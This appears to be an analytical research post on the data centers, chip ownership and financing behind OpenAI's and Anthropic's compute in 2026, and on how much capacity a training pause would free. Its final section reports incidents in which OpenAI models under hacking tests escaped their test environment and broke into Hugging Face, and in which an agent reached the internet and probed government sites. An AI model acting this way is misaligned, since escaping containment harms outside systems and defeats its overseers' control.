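**Abilene** is the only one of the seven known to be running, and sources disagree about how much of it was running earlier in the year. Epoch AI counted four working buildings and 0.6 GW in April. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, reported in June that the third and fourth buildings were still offline, and its comparison with Amazon's Indiana campus implies about 0.2 GW in March. Cleanview based its account of the delay on a press release from Crusoe, the developer, which is probably better evidence than a satellite image of a finished roof. Crusoe has said each building holds 50,000 Blackwell chips, so two buildings would hold roughly 250,000 H100e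 and four roughly 500,000.

Oracle said in a statement that the campus was "nearly complete" by November and that OpenAI had trained its Astra model there. It did not say how many buildings were running, how much of the campus the training run used, or whether the run also used other sites.

The next site is in **Shackelford County**, where Vantage is putting up ten buildings on 1,200 acres and has ordered more than 670 gas engines, with a combined output of 2.58 GW, to power them. Vantage was due to hand over the first building in late 2026. In its November statement, Oracle said the site was fully permitted and expected to receive racks of Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, in the coming weeks. Even if the racks arrived on schedule, they would need installation and testing, so little or none of the 2 GW would have been available for training at the end of the year.

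**Doña Ana County**, also called Project Jupiter, is the largest of the seven and has the most obvious obstacle, its gas supply. Its four buildings will run on natural gas, mainly through 2.45 GW of fuel cells. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied them. Cleanview warned that a further challenge from environmental groups could delay the project by years, and ServerNews has since reported that gas supply problems will delay the launch. Yet Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, still projects 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028, slightly more than it projected in April. That date looks optimistic unless the developers find another way to get gas.

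**Port Washington** and **Saline Township** will draw on the grid, so they avoid this problem. Vantage plans to get 70% of the Wisconsin site's power from solar, wind and battery storage. The utility DTE Energy will supply all the power for the Michigan site, which local residents have opposed. Both sites were at the foundation stage in early 2026 and are projected to be finished at the end of 2028. Construction has presumably progressed since, but neither is likely to have working chips by the end of 2026.

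**Milam County** may have had its first building by then, since regulatory filings pointed to delivery by October 2026. In September, however, SB Energy told investors that it expected its first data center revenue from another site, a 50-megawatt facility for SoftBank in Travis County, Texas, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). w.media also describes SB Energy's data center leases as not yet started. Besides the $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank, SB Energy raised $800 million in preferred equity from the investment firm Ares, as OpenAI (2026) announced in January. This money was for the whole company, so it doesn't show that the entire campus is financed.

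**Lordstown** hardly matters for a pause because it is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn make servers and other data center equipment. OpenAI had said that Lordstown and Milam County could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI saw no large data center under construction in Lordstown, and the town has since banned future ones.

Oracle's four unfinished sites add up to 6.9 GW, well above the 4.5 GW in its contract. Most of the gap is probably because the site total includes power for cooling and other uses, while the contract counts only computing equipment. Vantage lists the Shackelford County site at 1.4 GW of computing equipment, which Epoch AI converts to 2 GW of facility power. At the same ratio, 6.9 GW of facility power would support about 4.8 GW of equipment. Converge Digest's list, which uses the developers' own figures, gives about 4.9 GW for the same four sites. So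 the contract and the sites most likely cover the same machines, and adding 4.5 GW to the site totals would count them twice.

### What has the money behind it

Oracle said in November 2026 that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract. It had just raised about $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt at 7% to 8.5% interest, which completed a $40 billion funding program for its financial year. Oracle was responding to investors who worried about its growing dependence on OpenAI, so it had a strong incentive to sound confident.

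The claim is believable only if a lot of money comes from elsewhere. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 4.5 GW would cost about $170 billion. Developers such as Vantage and Related Digital pay for the buildings with money from their own investors and lenders, which covers part of the difference. Oracle also says it is relying on vendor financing, which lets it pay suppliers for equipment over time. It does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year, so it will depend on these arrangements for a while.

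Oracle can also save money by having customers supply their own hardware, which could affect who controls the chips. ServerNews reports that Oracle's backlog grew by $26 billion in its most recent quarter, and that the vast majority of contracts involve customers paying in advance, supplying their own hardware or something similar. If OpenAI supplied the hardware at a later Stargate site, Oracle could not rent those chips to anyone else without OpenAI's agreement. There is no sign yet that OpenAI will do this. Epoch AI's September page, the most recent check on ownership at any of the unfinished sites, still lists Oracle as the owner of the chips planned for New Mexico.

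The Pike County, Ohio, project is at an earlier stage but is larger than anything else OpenAI has signed. The lease covers about 8 GW of computing equipment, compared with perhaps 6 to 7 GW at all seven Stargate sites if the Shackelford ratio holds for them. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032. It says it wants the capacity for frontier training and its products, and will pay only as capacity becomes available. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

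SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for the Ohio site, which is meant to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Nvidia's guarantee covers the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW. This makes that part much more likely to go ahead, but the chips and the rest of the campus have no equivalent backing.

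OpenAI also has projects abroad, but they add little capacity that was certainly running in 2026. The largest is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 and its data center business Khazna were building a first phase of 1 GW, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Converge Digest listed 200 MW of it for 2026. A project of up to 0.5 GW in Argentina had only a letter of intent.

### Who holds the capacity for large training runs

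The dollar value of a supplier's deal with OpenAI is a poor measure of its importance for training, because one supplier could rent OpenAI more capacity overall than another and still have no single cluster as useful for that purpose.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was probably using mostly Microsoft's data centers. Abilene had two working buildings with a total of about 250,000 H100 equivalents, roughly 15% of what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using. The rest was elsewhere, and Microsoft had been supplying OpenAI the longest. Some of the capacity outside Abilene was serving ChatGPT users, and it may have been spread over many locations, so only part of it, of unknown size, was suited to a very large training run.

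Oracle probably moved ahead of Microsoft during 2026. Abilene can hold four times as much computing power as it had at the start of the year, and it is the only site that a supplier has publicly said OpenAI used to train its flagship model. But Microsoft has also kept growing, and there is no public list of the clusters it reserves for OpenAI. If several of them are large and OpenAI uses them for research, Microsoft could still have more training capacity in total. There is fairly good evidence that Oracle has the largest single training site, but its lead in total capacity is quite uncertain.

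Oracle is due to own the hardware for 8.1 of the roughly 9.5 GW planned at the seven US sites, or about 85%. If the Doña Ana County site in New Mexico were delayed, Oracle would still own about 80% of the rest. Oracle should own the hardware for most of OpenAI's new training capacity until the Ohio campus opens in 2028, unless Microsoft or Amazon has a large cluster that isn't publicly known or OpenAI decides to buy its own chips.

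## Whose data centers Anthropic uses

Anthropic rents compute from more companies than OpenAI does. Its contracts are also much better documented, because it published its S-1 in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. Amazon and Google account for most of the capacity, in gigawatts, that suppliers have promised Anthropic. But about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 probably went to SpaceX, which became a supplier only in May.

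Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in the November 10 version of its S-1, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends to 2045, so most of the money is for machines that haven't been installed yet.

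### The suppliers and their contracts

The dates and most of the dollar figures below come from the S-1, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's account of these deals omits gigawatts and sites, so those details come from other sources of varying quality. Anthropic itself announced the size of the Amazon deal. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a guide for investors, gives the size of the chip lease through Broadcom. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary by a holder of Anthropic shares, gives the reported locations of those chips.

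IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes the SpaceX site, and the Croatian outlet tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* covers the original Microsoft deal. Kobie's *Reports* (2026) and Hsiao's *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* (2026) give the Nscale details. Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (2026) gives the price of the deal with Volta, a cloud startup, and Park's *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (2026) gives the size. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* repeats the CoreWeave figure from a press report. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) lists the deal with Fluidstack, which develops and runs data centers.

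| Owner of the chips | Sites | Size | Dollars | Length | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Project Rainier in Indiana, a site in Mississippi, other AWS data centers | Up to 5 GW of new capacity | At least $110 billion | Ten years, to April 2036 | May 2026 | Tom's Hardware, Anthropic |
| Google | Google Cloud data centers | No figure | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | April 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
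| Google and other TPU providers | Not named | No figure | $125–150 billion, estimated | Not stated | 2028–2031 | Tom's Hardware |
| Finance companies leasing out TPUs from Broadcom | Reportedly New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana | About 3.5 GW from 2027 | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five years per lease | Some in 2026, more from 2027 | Tom's Hardware, InterCapital, Augment |
| SpaceX | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1, no total | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | May 2026, in full by December | Tom's Hardware, IBTimes UK, InterCapital |
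| Microsoft | Azure data centers | Up to 1 GW in the 2025 plan | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | November 2026 | Tom's Hardware, tportal |
| Nscale | Monarch campus, West Virginia | 460 MW | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years, into 2033 | Around 2027, judging by the term | Tom's Hardware, Kobie, Hsiao |
| Lambda | Not named | No figure | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Not stated | Tom's Hardware |
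| Not clear (AMD chips) | Not named | No figure | Over $20 billion, expected | Not stated | 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
| Volta | Norway | 133 MW | $10 billion | Six years | Not stated | Stanciuc, Park |
| CoreWeave | Not named | No figure | $6.8 billion, reported | Not stated | Not stated | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Not clear (Fluidstack runs the buildings) | United States | No figure | $50 billion | Not stated | Not stated | ServerNews |

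The rows can't be added into a meaningful total because some figures are minimums, others are maximums, and the Fluidstack buildings may well house chips that are also counted in another row.

Figures for these deals go out of date quickly. Microsoft's contract began in November 2025 as a $30 billion plan. It stood at $31.4 billion in a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, and at $44.9 billion in the public version a month later. The SpaceX ceiling rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion between the same two documents. The September figures are from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

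### Amazon and Project Rainier

Amazon is the supplier most clearly tied to training. In April 2026, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads" and said it was using over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Many of these chips are in Project Rainier, which the two companies launched together.

A million Trainium2 chips equal roughly 670,000 H100e. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range for Amazon's Indiana and Mississippi sites at the end of 2025, which makes sense if some of the chips arrived in early 2026.

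The size of the new contract is less clear. Anthropic described it as a commitment of more than $100 billion over ten years that secures up to 5 GW. Spending $110 billion over ten years would come to $11 billion a year, or $2.2 billion per gigawatt if all 5 GW ran throughout, while OpenAI's deals come to about $13 billion per gigawatt a year. Trainium is cheaper than Nvidia's chips, but surely not six times cheaper, and a slow ramp-up would explain only part of the gap. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic's minimum of $11 billion a year would rent about 0.85 GW.

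The most likely explanation is that the 5 GW is an upper limit that Anthropic can grow into, and the guaranteed payments cover only a fraction of it. This fits the delivery schedule. Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of 2026 and gave no dates for the other 4 GW. In a pause, Anthropic could most easily do without that later capacity, because Amazon may not have built it and Anthropic may not yet owe anything for it.

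Some of the new Amazon capacity is only for inference (running trained models). The agreement adds machines for Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling AI models to its cloud customers, and more inference capacity in Asia and Europe.

### Google's chips, by two routes

Anthropic gets TPUs in two ways, which leave different companies in control of the hardware.

The first is an ordinary cloud contract. Google owns the chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its data centers, and Anthropic pays at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. That is a little under $16 billion a year, which would buy about 1.2 GW at the price OpenAI pays. Anthropic used TPUs before this contract began, and announced in October 2025 that it would use more.

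The second route goes through Broadcom, the chip company that supplies Google's TPUs. Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom in April for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs starting in 2027, the vast majority of them in the United States. InterCapital gives a figure of about 3.5 GW for deliveries from 2027 to 2031. Anthropic will lease the equipment for five years at a time and put it in buildings it arranges separately. ServerNews reports that Anthropic can use these TPUs without Google's direct involvement.

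A separate company, rather than Broadcom, will own some of the Broadcom chips Anthropic uses. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will spend $63 billion on Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The company exists only to own this equipment, and the banks have a claim on the chips themselves, not on buildings as at Abilene.

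The lenders needed reassurance about Anthropic, much as they had about OpenAI. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Broadcom therefore agreed that if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to reach the guaranteed $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's total exposure could reach about $43 billion.

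Broadcom has taken on a real risk, because it may be hard to find new customers for used TPUs. Andrew Giudici of KBRA, a ratings agency, said they carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers have software that runs on them. Google is an exception, since its own AI lab already trains on TPUs. If the machines went back to the lenders, which would take a default and not just a pause, Google would be a natural buyer, and perhaps the only one able to use gigawatts of them quickly.

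### Nvidia chips from SpaceX, Microsoft and the younger clouds

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX first covered all of Colossus 1, and further agreements expanded it between May and October 2026. SpaceX initially disclosed payments of about $1.25 billion a month. These should rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side can end the agreements at short notice from early 2027.

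Anthropic reported that $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute expense in the third quarter was for short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on long contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX earned almost exactly the same amount that quarter from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Neither company has confirmed that the two figures refer to the same payments, but the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

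SpaceX's share of Anthropic's spending is larger than its share of the chips Anthropic uses. At the price OpenAI pays, $3.1 billion a month would rent almost 3 GW. But SpaceX reported only 1.7 GW of total computing capacity at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, and it uses some of that to train its own models. So Anthropic is almost certainly getting well under 3 GW and paying well above the usual rate. Elon Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW from SpaceX, but there is no contract for it, and he has an obvious interest in making demand look high.

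Microsoft's capacity is only just starting to come online. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft run from November 2026 and average about $6.9 billion a year, enough to rent roughly half a gigawatt. The 2025 plan was for up to 1 GW of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, so, as with Amazon, the guaranteed payments probably cover less than the full amount.

The neoclouds' contracts are large for companies of their age, and several depend on things that haven't happened yet. Volta launched about a week before its $10 billion deal. Nscale's West Virginia campus was still being planned in August, and Nscale has only promised its "best efforts" to find the financing. Of Lambda's $41.3 billion, $34.9 billion depends on Lambda securing a lease on the building. Volta's price works out at $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year and Nscale's at about $16 billion, so the reported sizes of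 133 MW and 460 MW look plausible. Together the two sites would provide around 0.6 GW, much less than the Amazon capacity due in 2026 alone.

CoreWeave's reported $6.8 billion is smaller still, and less than a third of its business with OpenAI.

### What is running and what comes later

The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* tried to count all of the company's compute deals in September 2026. According to ServerNews' summary, the deals since October 2025 came to 14.8 GW, of which Google and Amazon were to provide 11 GW. A source also said Anthropic had earlier reserved another 1 to 2 GW. If Amazon's share is the full 5 GW, Google's would be about 6 GW, including the 3.5 GW through Broadcom.

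Three weeks later, Reuters published a total of $518 billion for contracts with six partners (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD). It leaves out Nscale, Lambda and Fluidstack, which The Information's list includes, so it does not confirm the earlier figure. Tom's Hardware later added up the deals named in the public S-1 and got $782 billion to $807 billion, including the TPUs that Anthropic expects to need from 2028. The $900.9 billion in the November filing is Anthropic's own total and the best guide of these to what it has signed, though it gives little indication of what Anthropic can use today.

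In late 2026, the working capacity included:

- The million or so Trainium2 chips at Amazon, plus whatever part of the new capacity Amazon had delivered.
- TPUs in Google's cloud, and the first of those leased through Broadcom.
- Colossus 1, and a growing part of SpaceX's other capacity.
- The first data center that Anthropic had arranged for itself.

Microsoft's capacity was beginning to arrive, and CoreWeave may also have been supplying some. Most of the Broadcom TPUs, all the AMD chips and probably everything from Nscale come in 2027 or later.

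Adding nearly 1 GW from Amazon and 0.3 GW from Colossus 1 to the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo gives a rough total of 2.7 GW, not counting additions from Google and Microsoft or the rest of SpaceX's. The memo's forecast of 3 to 4 GW for the end of 2026 therefore looks reasonable. Other forecasts of 5 to 6 GW would require large deliveries that neither Anthropic nor its suppliers have announced. If 3 to 4 GW is right, Anthropic was using roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 16 or 17 GW it had contracted by September.

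Some of the rest is not firm. Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion of the commitments in the early November filing could end early or depended on conditions, such as the supplier getting financing, a building or a permit. Only $4.3 billion of that was due before October 2027. A pause in 2027 would therefore come before most of this uncertain capacity existed. It might well stop some of it from being built, since a supplier that still needed a loan could find it harder to get one after its customer had stopped training.

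### Where Anthropic trains Claude

Neither Anthropic nor its suppliers seem to have named a training site for any particular Claude model, as Oracle did for Astra. What they have said is more general:

| Capacity | Known or likely use |
|---|---|
| Trainium2 at Amazon, including Project Rainier | Training and serving, as Anthropic has confirmed |
| Google TPUs | Training and serving, with no split by site |
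| Microsoft Azure | Training was among the stated purposes in 2025 |
| SpaceX | Probably bought mainly to meet customer demand |
| Machines behind Bedrock and the Google and Microsoft equivalents | Serving the cloud companies' own customers |

Project Rainier is the best candidate for Anthropic's main training site. At the end of 2025, its Indiana campus alone had nearly twice the working capacity of Abilene, and Amazon is Anthropic's primary training partner. But Anthropic quite possibly also trains large models on TPUs, which it has used alongside Trainium for some time.

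The evidence on whether Anthropic trains on SpaceX's machines is indirect. The Information connects the SpaceX deal to a surge in demand for Claude Code and Cowork, two of Anthropic's products, and Anthropic says it buys short-term compute when demand is high. Even if Anthropic used SpaceX's machines only to serve customers, they could still help training by freeing more of its other clusters for research.

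Anthropic can make such swaps because it spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip and cloud. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) compares this software to a router. With it, a training pause wouldn't necessarily leave the machines that had been doing the training idle. Anthropic could, for example, move customer traffic onto Rainier and give up its most expensive rented capacity. The machines that reached the market might then be SpaceX's Nvidia chips, which almost any AI developer could use, even if most of the canceled training had been on Trainium.

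### What several chip families mean for control

Anthropic has long said it uses three families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. AMD's will become the fourth when the first machines arrive in 2027. Because it has several suppliers, Anthropic could shift some of its work to Google or a neocloud if Amazon raised its prices or ran short of chips. No single supplier could shut Anthropic down, though replacing a cluster the size of Rainier would take a while.

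The protection is limited because the largest suppliers are also competitors. Google and Amazon account for about three quarters of the gigawatts in The Information's count, and both design the chips and develop their own AI models. If Google gets most of the later TPU orders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for about two thirds of the dollar value of the deals Tom's Hardware added up. The Broadcom leases make up another fifth. Only about 13% is with Nscale, Lambda and AMD, none of which has a frontier lab.

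Anthropic warned investors that its big suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its business from the capacity it orders. It also said that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its investors, customers and distributors. Warnings of this kind are standard in a prospectus. They show that Anthropic takes seriously the possibility of a supplier taking capacity away, but not that any supplier has done so.

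The type of chip also affects who could use a cluster that Anthropic gave up:

- **Trainium** is available only from Amazon, so Amazon would decide who got it next. OpenAI, which reportedly has a Trainium contract of its own, is one possible taker.
- **TPUs** in Google's cloud would go back to Google. Those leased through Broadcom would stay with Anthropic until the lease ended or it defaulted.
- **Nvidia** chips have the most potential users and the most owners, including SpaceX, which could put them straight to work on its own models.

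Because Anthropic uses several suppliers, it would be harder for any one rival to gain everything in a pause, but three or four rivals would each be well placed to gain a part.

### Anthropic's own sites and power

Anthropic is trying to rely less on these companies. Under its Anthropic Direct program, it leases chips and places them in dedicated data centers that other firms build and run for it. The first opened in 2026. Anthropic doesn't own these data centers, although some press reports describe it as setting up its own. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

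Anthropic rents data centers from several kinds of company. Fluidstack's deal is worth $50 billion, the same amount that Anthropic promised in November 2025 to invest in American computing infrastructure. Macquarie, an Australian investment company, and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, will pay for and own further US sites, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). Riot Platforms and TeraWulf both started in bitcoin mining. Riot has a $9.1 billion agreement for 191 MW, and TeraWulf has a lease for 401 MW in Kentucky that starts in 2027 and 2028. By September Anthropic had also signed more than a dozen letters of intent with developers, which usually commit neither side to much.

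Anthropic signs for a data center building before it signs for the chips. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that buildings take longer but cost less, so it can put off the larger expense "until our specific compute needs are more certain." This also lets Anthropic slow down cheaply. If it paused before ordering the chips for a site, it would owe rent on an empty building, but a competitor would have no cluster to take over.

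For sites that already have chips, the main difference from a cloud contract is the owner. Macquarie, GIC and the company that will own the Broadcom equipment have no AI labs of their own that would want spare machines. As long as Anthropic pays, it decides what runs there. Some of the power and data center contracts run for 20 years, but the chip leases last only five, so a very long pause could leave Anthropic with powered buildings and no chips to put in them.

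Power is the one area where Anthropic seems to be buying equipment. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion in late September to 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier. Anthropic took over orders that OnePWR had placed with Caterpillar, and the deal includes the engineering and construction needed to install the generators. They should become available over the next two years.

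Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company responded to Fortune. But the bank that advised OnePWR had already announced a $3.4 billion sale to a "frontier AI lab," so the only real doubt is whether Anthropic was the buyer. No one has publicly disclosed a site for the generators.

The generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, about a twentieth of the cost of a complete AI data center, but they could give Anthropic a good deal of influence over a site because electrical equipment can take years to get. If Anthropic left a building that ran on generators it owned, the landlord couldn't offer the next tenant power unless Anthropic agreed to sell or rent out the generators. In some places, Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center provider's power contract. It has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need, though it is still working out how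 to apply its electricity pledges to capacity it rents in existing data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

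## How much capacity a training pause frees

A pause can help a competitor only if it frees some of the paused lab's machines, and how many it frees depends mainly on what the lab stops. At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have freed about half of its fleet by stopping everything except serving customers, or about a seventh by stopping a single training run on the scale of its largest. The pauses OpenAI ordered in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have other uses for spare chips.

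### What a lab can halt

Developers usually train a frontier model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to find out which methods are worth using at full size, then carry out the final run, the full-size run that produces a model for release. A pause can stop some or all of this work.

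| What the lab halts | Machines that lose their work | Machines that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain RL runs | Those assigned to these runs | Pretraining, other RL, experiments, serving customers |
| All frontier training | Those on final runs, at either stage | Experiments, evaluations, serving customers |
| Research as well | All R&D machines | Serving customers |

If a lab halts only certain RL runs, the most obvious use for the freed chips is other research, such as experiments or pretraining the next model. If it halts all frontier training, it can't pretrain that model but can still run experiments. The chips have no R&D use left only if the lab stops research too.

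Real halts don't follow these lines exactly. RL involves a lot of inference, because a model has to produce an attempt before software can score it. A ban on running a model can therefore stop its training too. Researchers also use finished models in their daily work. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside developers pay. A thousand researchers at that rate would use about $220 million a year, less than half a percent of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The average is probably higher than the median, since a few people can use very large amounts. Even so, a research halt that let staff keep their coding agents would probably free nearly as much capacity as one that didn't.

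### How much goes to research

Based on reported figures, Epoch AI attributes half of OpenAI's compute to R&D. That half came to about 0.87 million H100e at the end of 2025. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's fleet, half of the fleet would have been about as large as SpaceXAI's entire fleet.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 also went to research and training, and Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the share. Claude sales through other companies' clouds brought in 20 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue and used about 10% of its total compute. If its other sales used about as much compute per dollar, inference took 40 to 50% of the total and R&D took 50 to 60%. R&D would then have been using 0.6 to 0.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If both labs had halted all research and training at the same time, they would have freed about 1.5 million H100e,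 nearly as much as Google DeepMind was using in total.

R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell from 2024 to 2025, and it could well have fallen below half in 2026 as the number of customers grew. But the fleet has grown too. If it doubled to 3.5 million H100e and R&D's share fell to 40%, a full research halt would free 1.4 million H100e, considerably more than at the end of 2025. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware concluded from Anthropic's S-1 that most of the company's compute goes to R&D.

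### What a single run uses

Pausing only final training runs would free much less. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. If that was still true at the end of 2025, final training runs were using less than half of OpenAI's R&D compute, or under 0.44 million H100e.

GPT-6 Astra's training run allows a more direct estimate. It was OpenAI's largest to date and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the company's Texas Stargate site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios doesn't name the type of chip, but Oracle equipped the site, in Abilene, with Nvidia GB200s, which count as 2.53 H100e each. At that rate, 100,000 GB200s equal about 250,000 H100e, the capacity of two of the campus's eight buildings.

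That is about 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or 29% of the half that went to R&D. The share at the time of the run was probably smaller, since OpenAI was adding capacity throughout 2026. But it could have been larger, because "more than 100,000" is a minimum and OpenAI may have had other large runs going at the same time.

If only final training runs stop, the freed capacity falls from 0.87 million H100e to roughly 0.25 to 0.4 million. A quarter of a million H100e was roughly enough for OpenAI to train its flagship model, so if the freed chips are in one place, a competitor that gets them could attempt a run of the same size. For a rival that already has plenty of chips but no free cluster that large, having the chips at one site could matter more than how many there are.

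The capacity a pause frees also depends on when it begins. A final run occupies its machines for a limited period, and afterwards the lab can use them for experiments or for serving the new model. A pause that begins between two final runs might idle no machines at first, even if it prevents a very large run that was about to start.

### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI has paused training twice over safety. The first pause followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The second came in September, after an agent in a training run reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions.

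OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) give the details of the first pause. The main accounts of the September pause are IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic described its own measures in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

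| Halt | What stopped | What continued | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, right after the July incident | Frontier models running in research clusters with code or internet tools | Other research and products | In stages |
| OpenAI, two weeks after the incident was found | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | That run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | August 28 |
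| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Products, apparently | October 1 |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cyber evaluations | Other training, apparently | After several weeks, for the environments |

The first pause halted certain RL runs and restricted the running of the most capable models, so it was much narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that it was not pausing all research, training or customer-facing products. The pause also ended gradually. When OpenAI described it on August 18, many Astra jobs had yet to move to more secure environments, and on September 1 the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

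It is unclear whether the hold on the largest run freed any machines. In August OpenAI called the run "planned", which suggests that it hadn't started, but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run. If the run had not begun, OpenAI may have kept its existing experiments on the same chips for a few more weeks.

The September halt was wider, since it also covered evaluation and the use of tools by the most capable models. OpenAI later wrote that it had resumed "internal inference", as ANI quotes it, so the restriction most likely applied only to OpenAI's own use of the models and not to customers' use of Astra, which OpenAI had already released.

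OpenAI ended that halt on October 1, after it tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says the halt lasted 11 days, counting from September 20, when it stopped the run in which the agent had reached the internet. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided on the broader pause only on Friday, September 25, so the full halt probably lasted about six days. OpenAI also told AP, Condon's news agency, that it expected to have to pause again.

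Anthropic's measures were probably smaller. Shortly before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The post about paused RL environments followed on August 31. An environment is a set of practice tasks for a model, together with the software that scores its attempts. A lab can remove some environments from a run and continue with the rest, so this kind of pause may not free any chips.

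### Where OpenAI's machines went

OpenAI did not disclose in either of its posts how many chips the first pause affected or what those chips did instead. The details it did disclose suggest that they were used for other work inside the company. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new secure environments first, and it kept running smaller training jobs to test its safeguards. In the newsletter, it wrote that it was slowing some of its most advanced runs to speed up work on safeguards and was investing computing resources in that work.

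Heath (2026) likewise reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. "Resources" could mean staff or chips, and the engineers who rebuilt the research environments may have been scarcer than the chips. None of this shows that safety work used all the capacity the halted runs freed.

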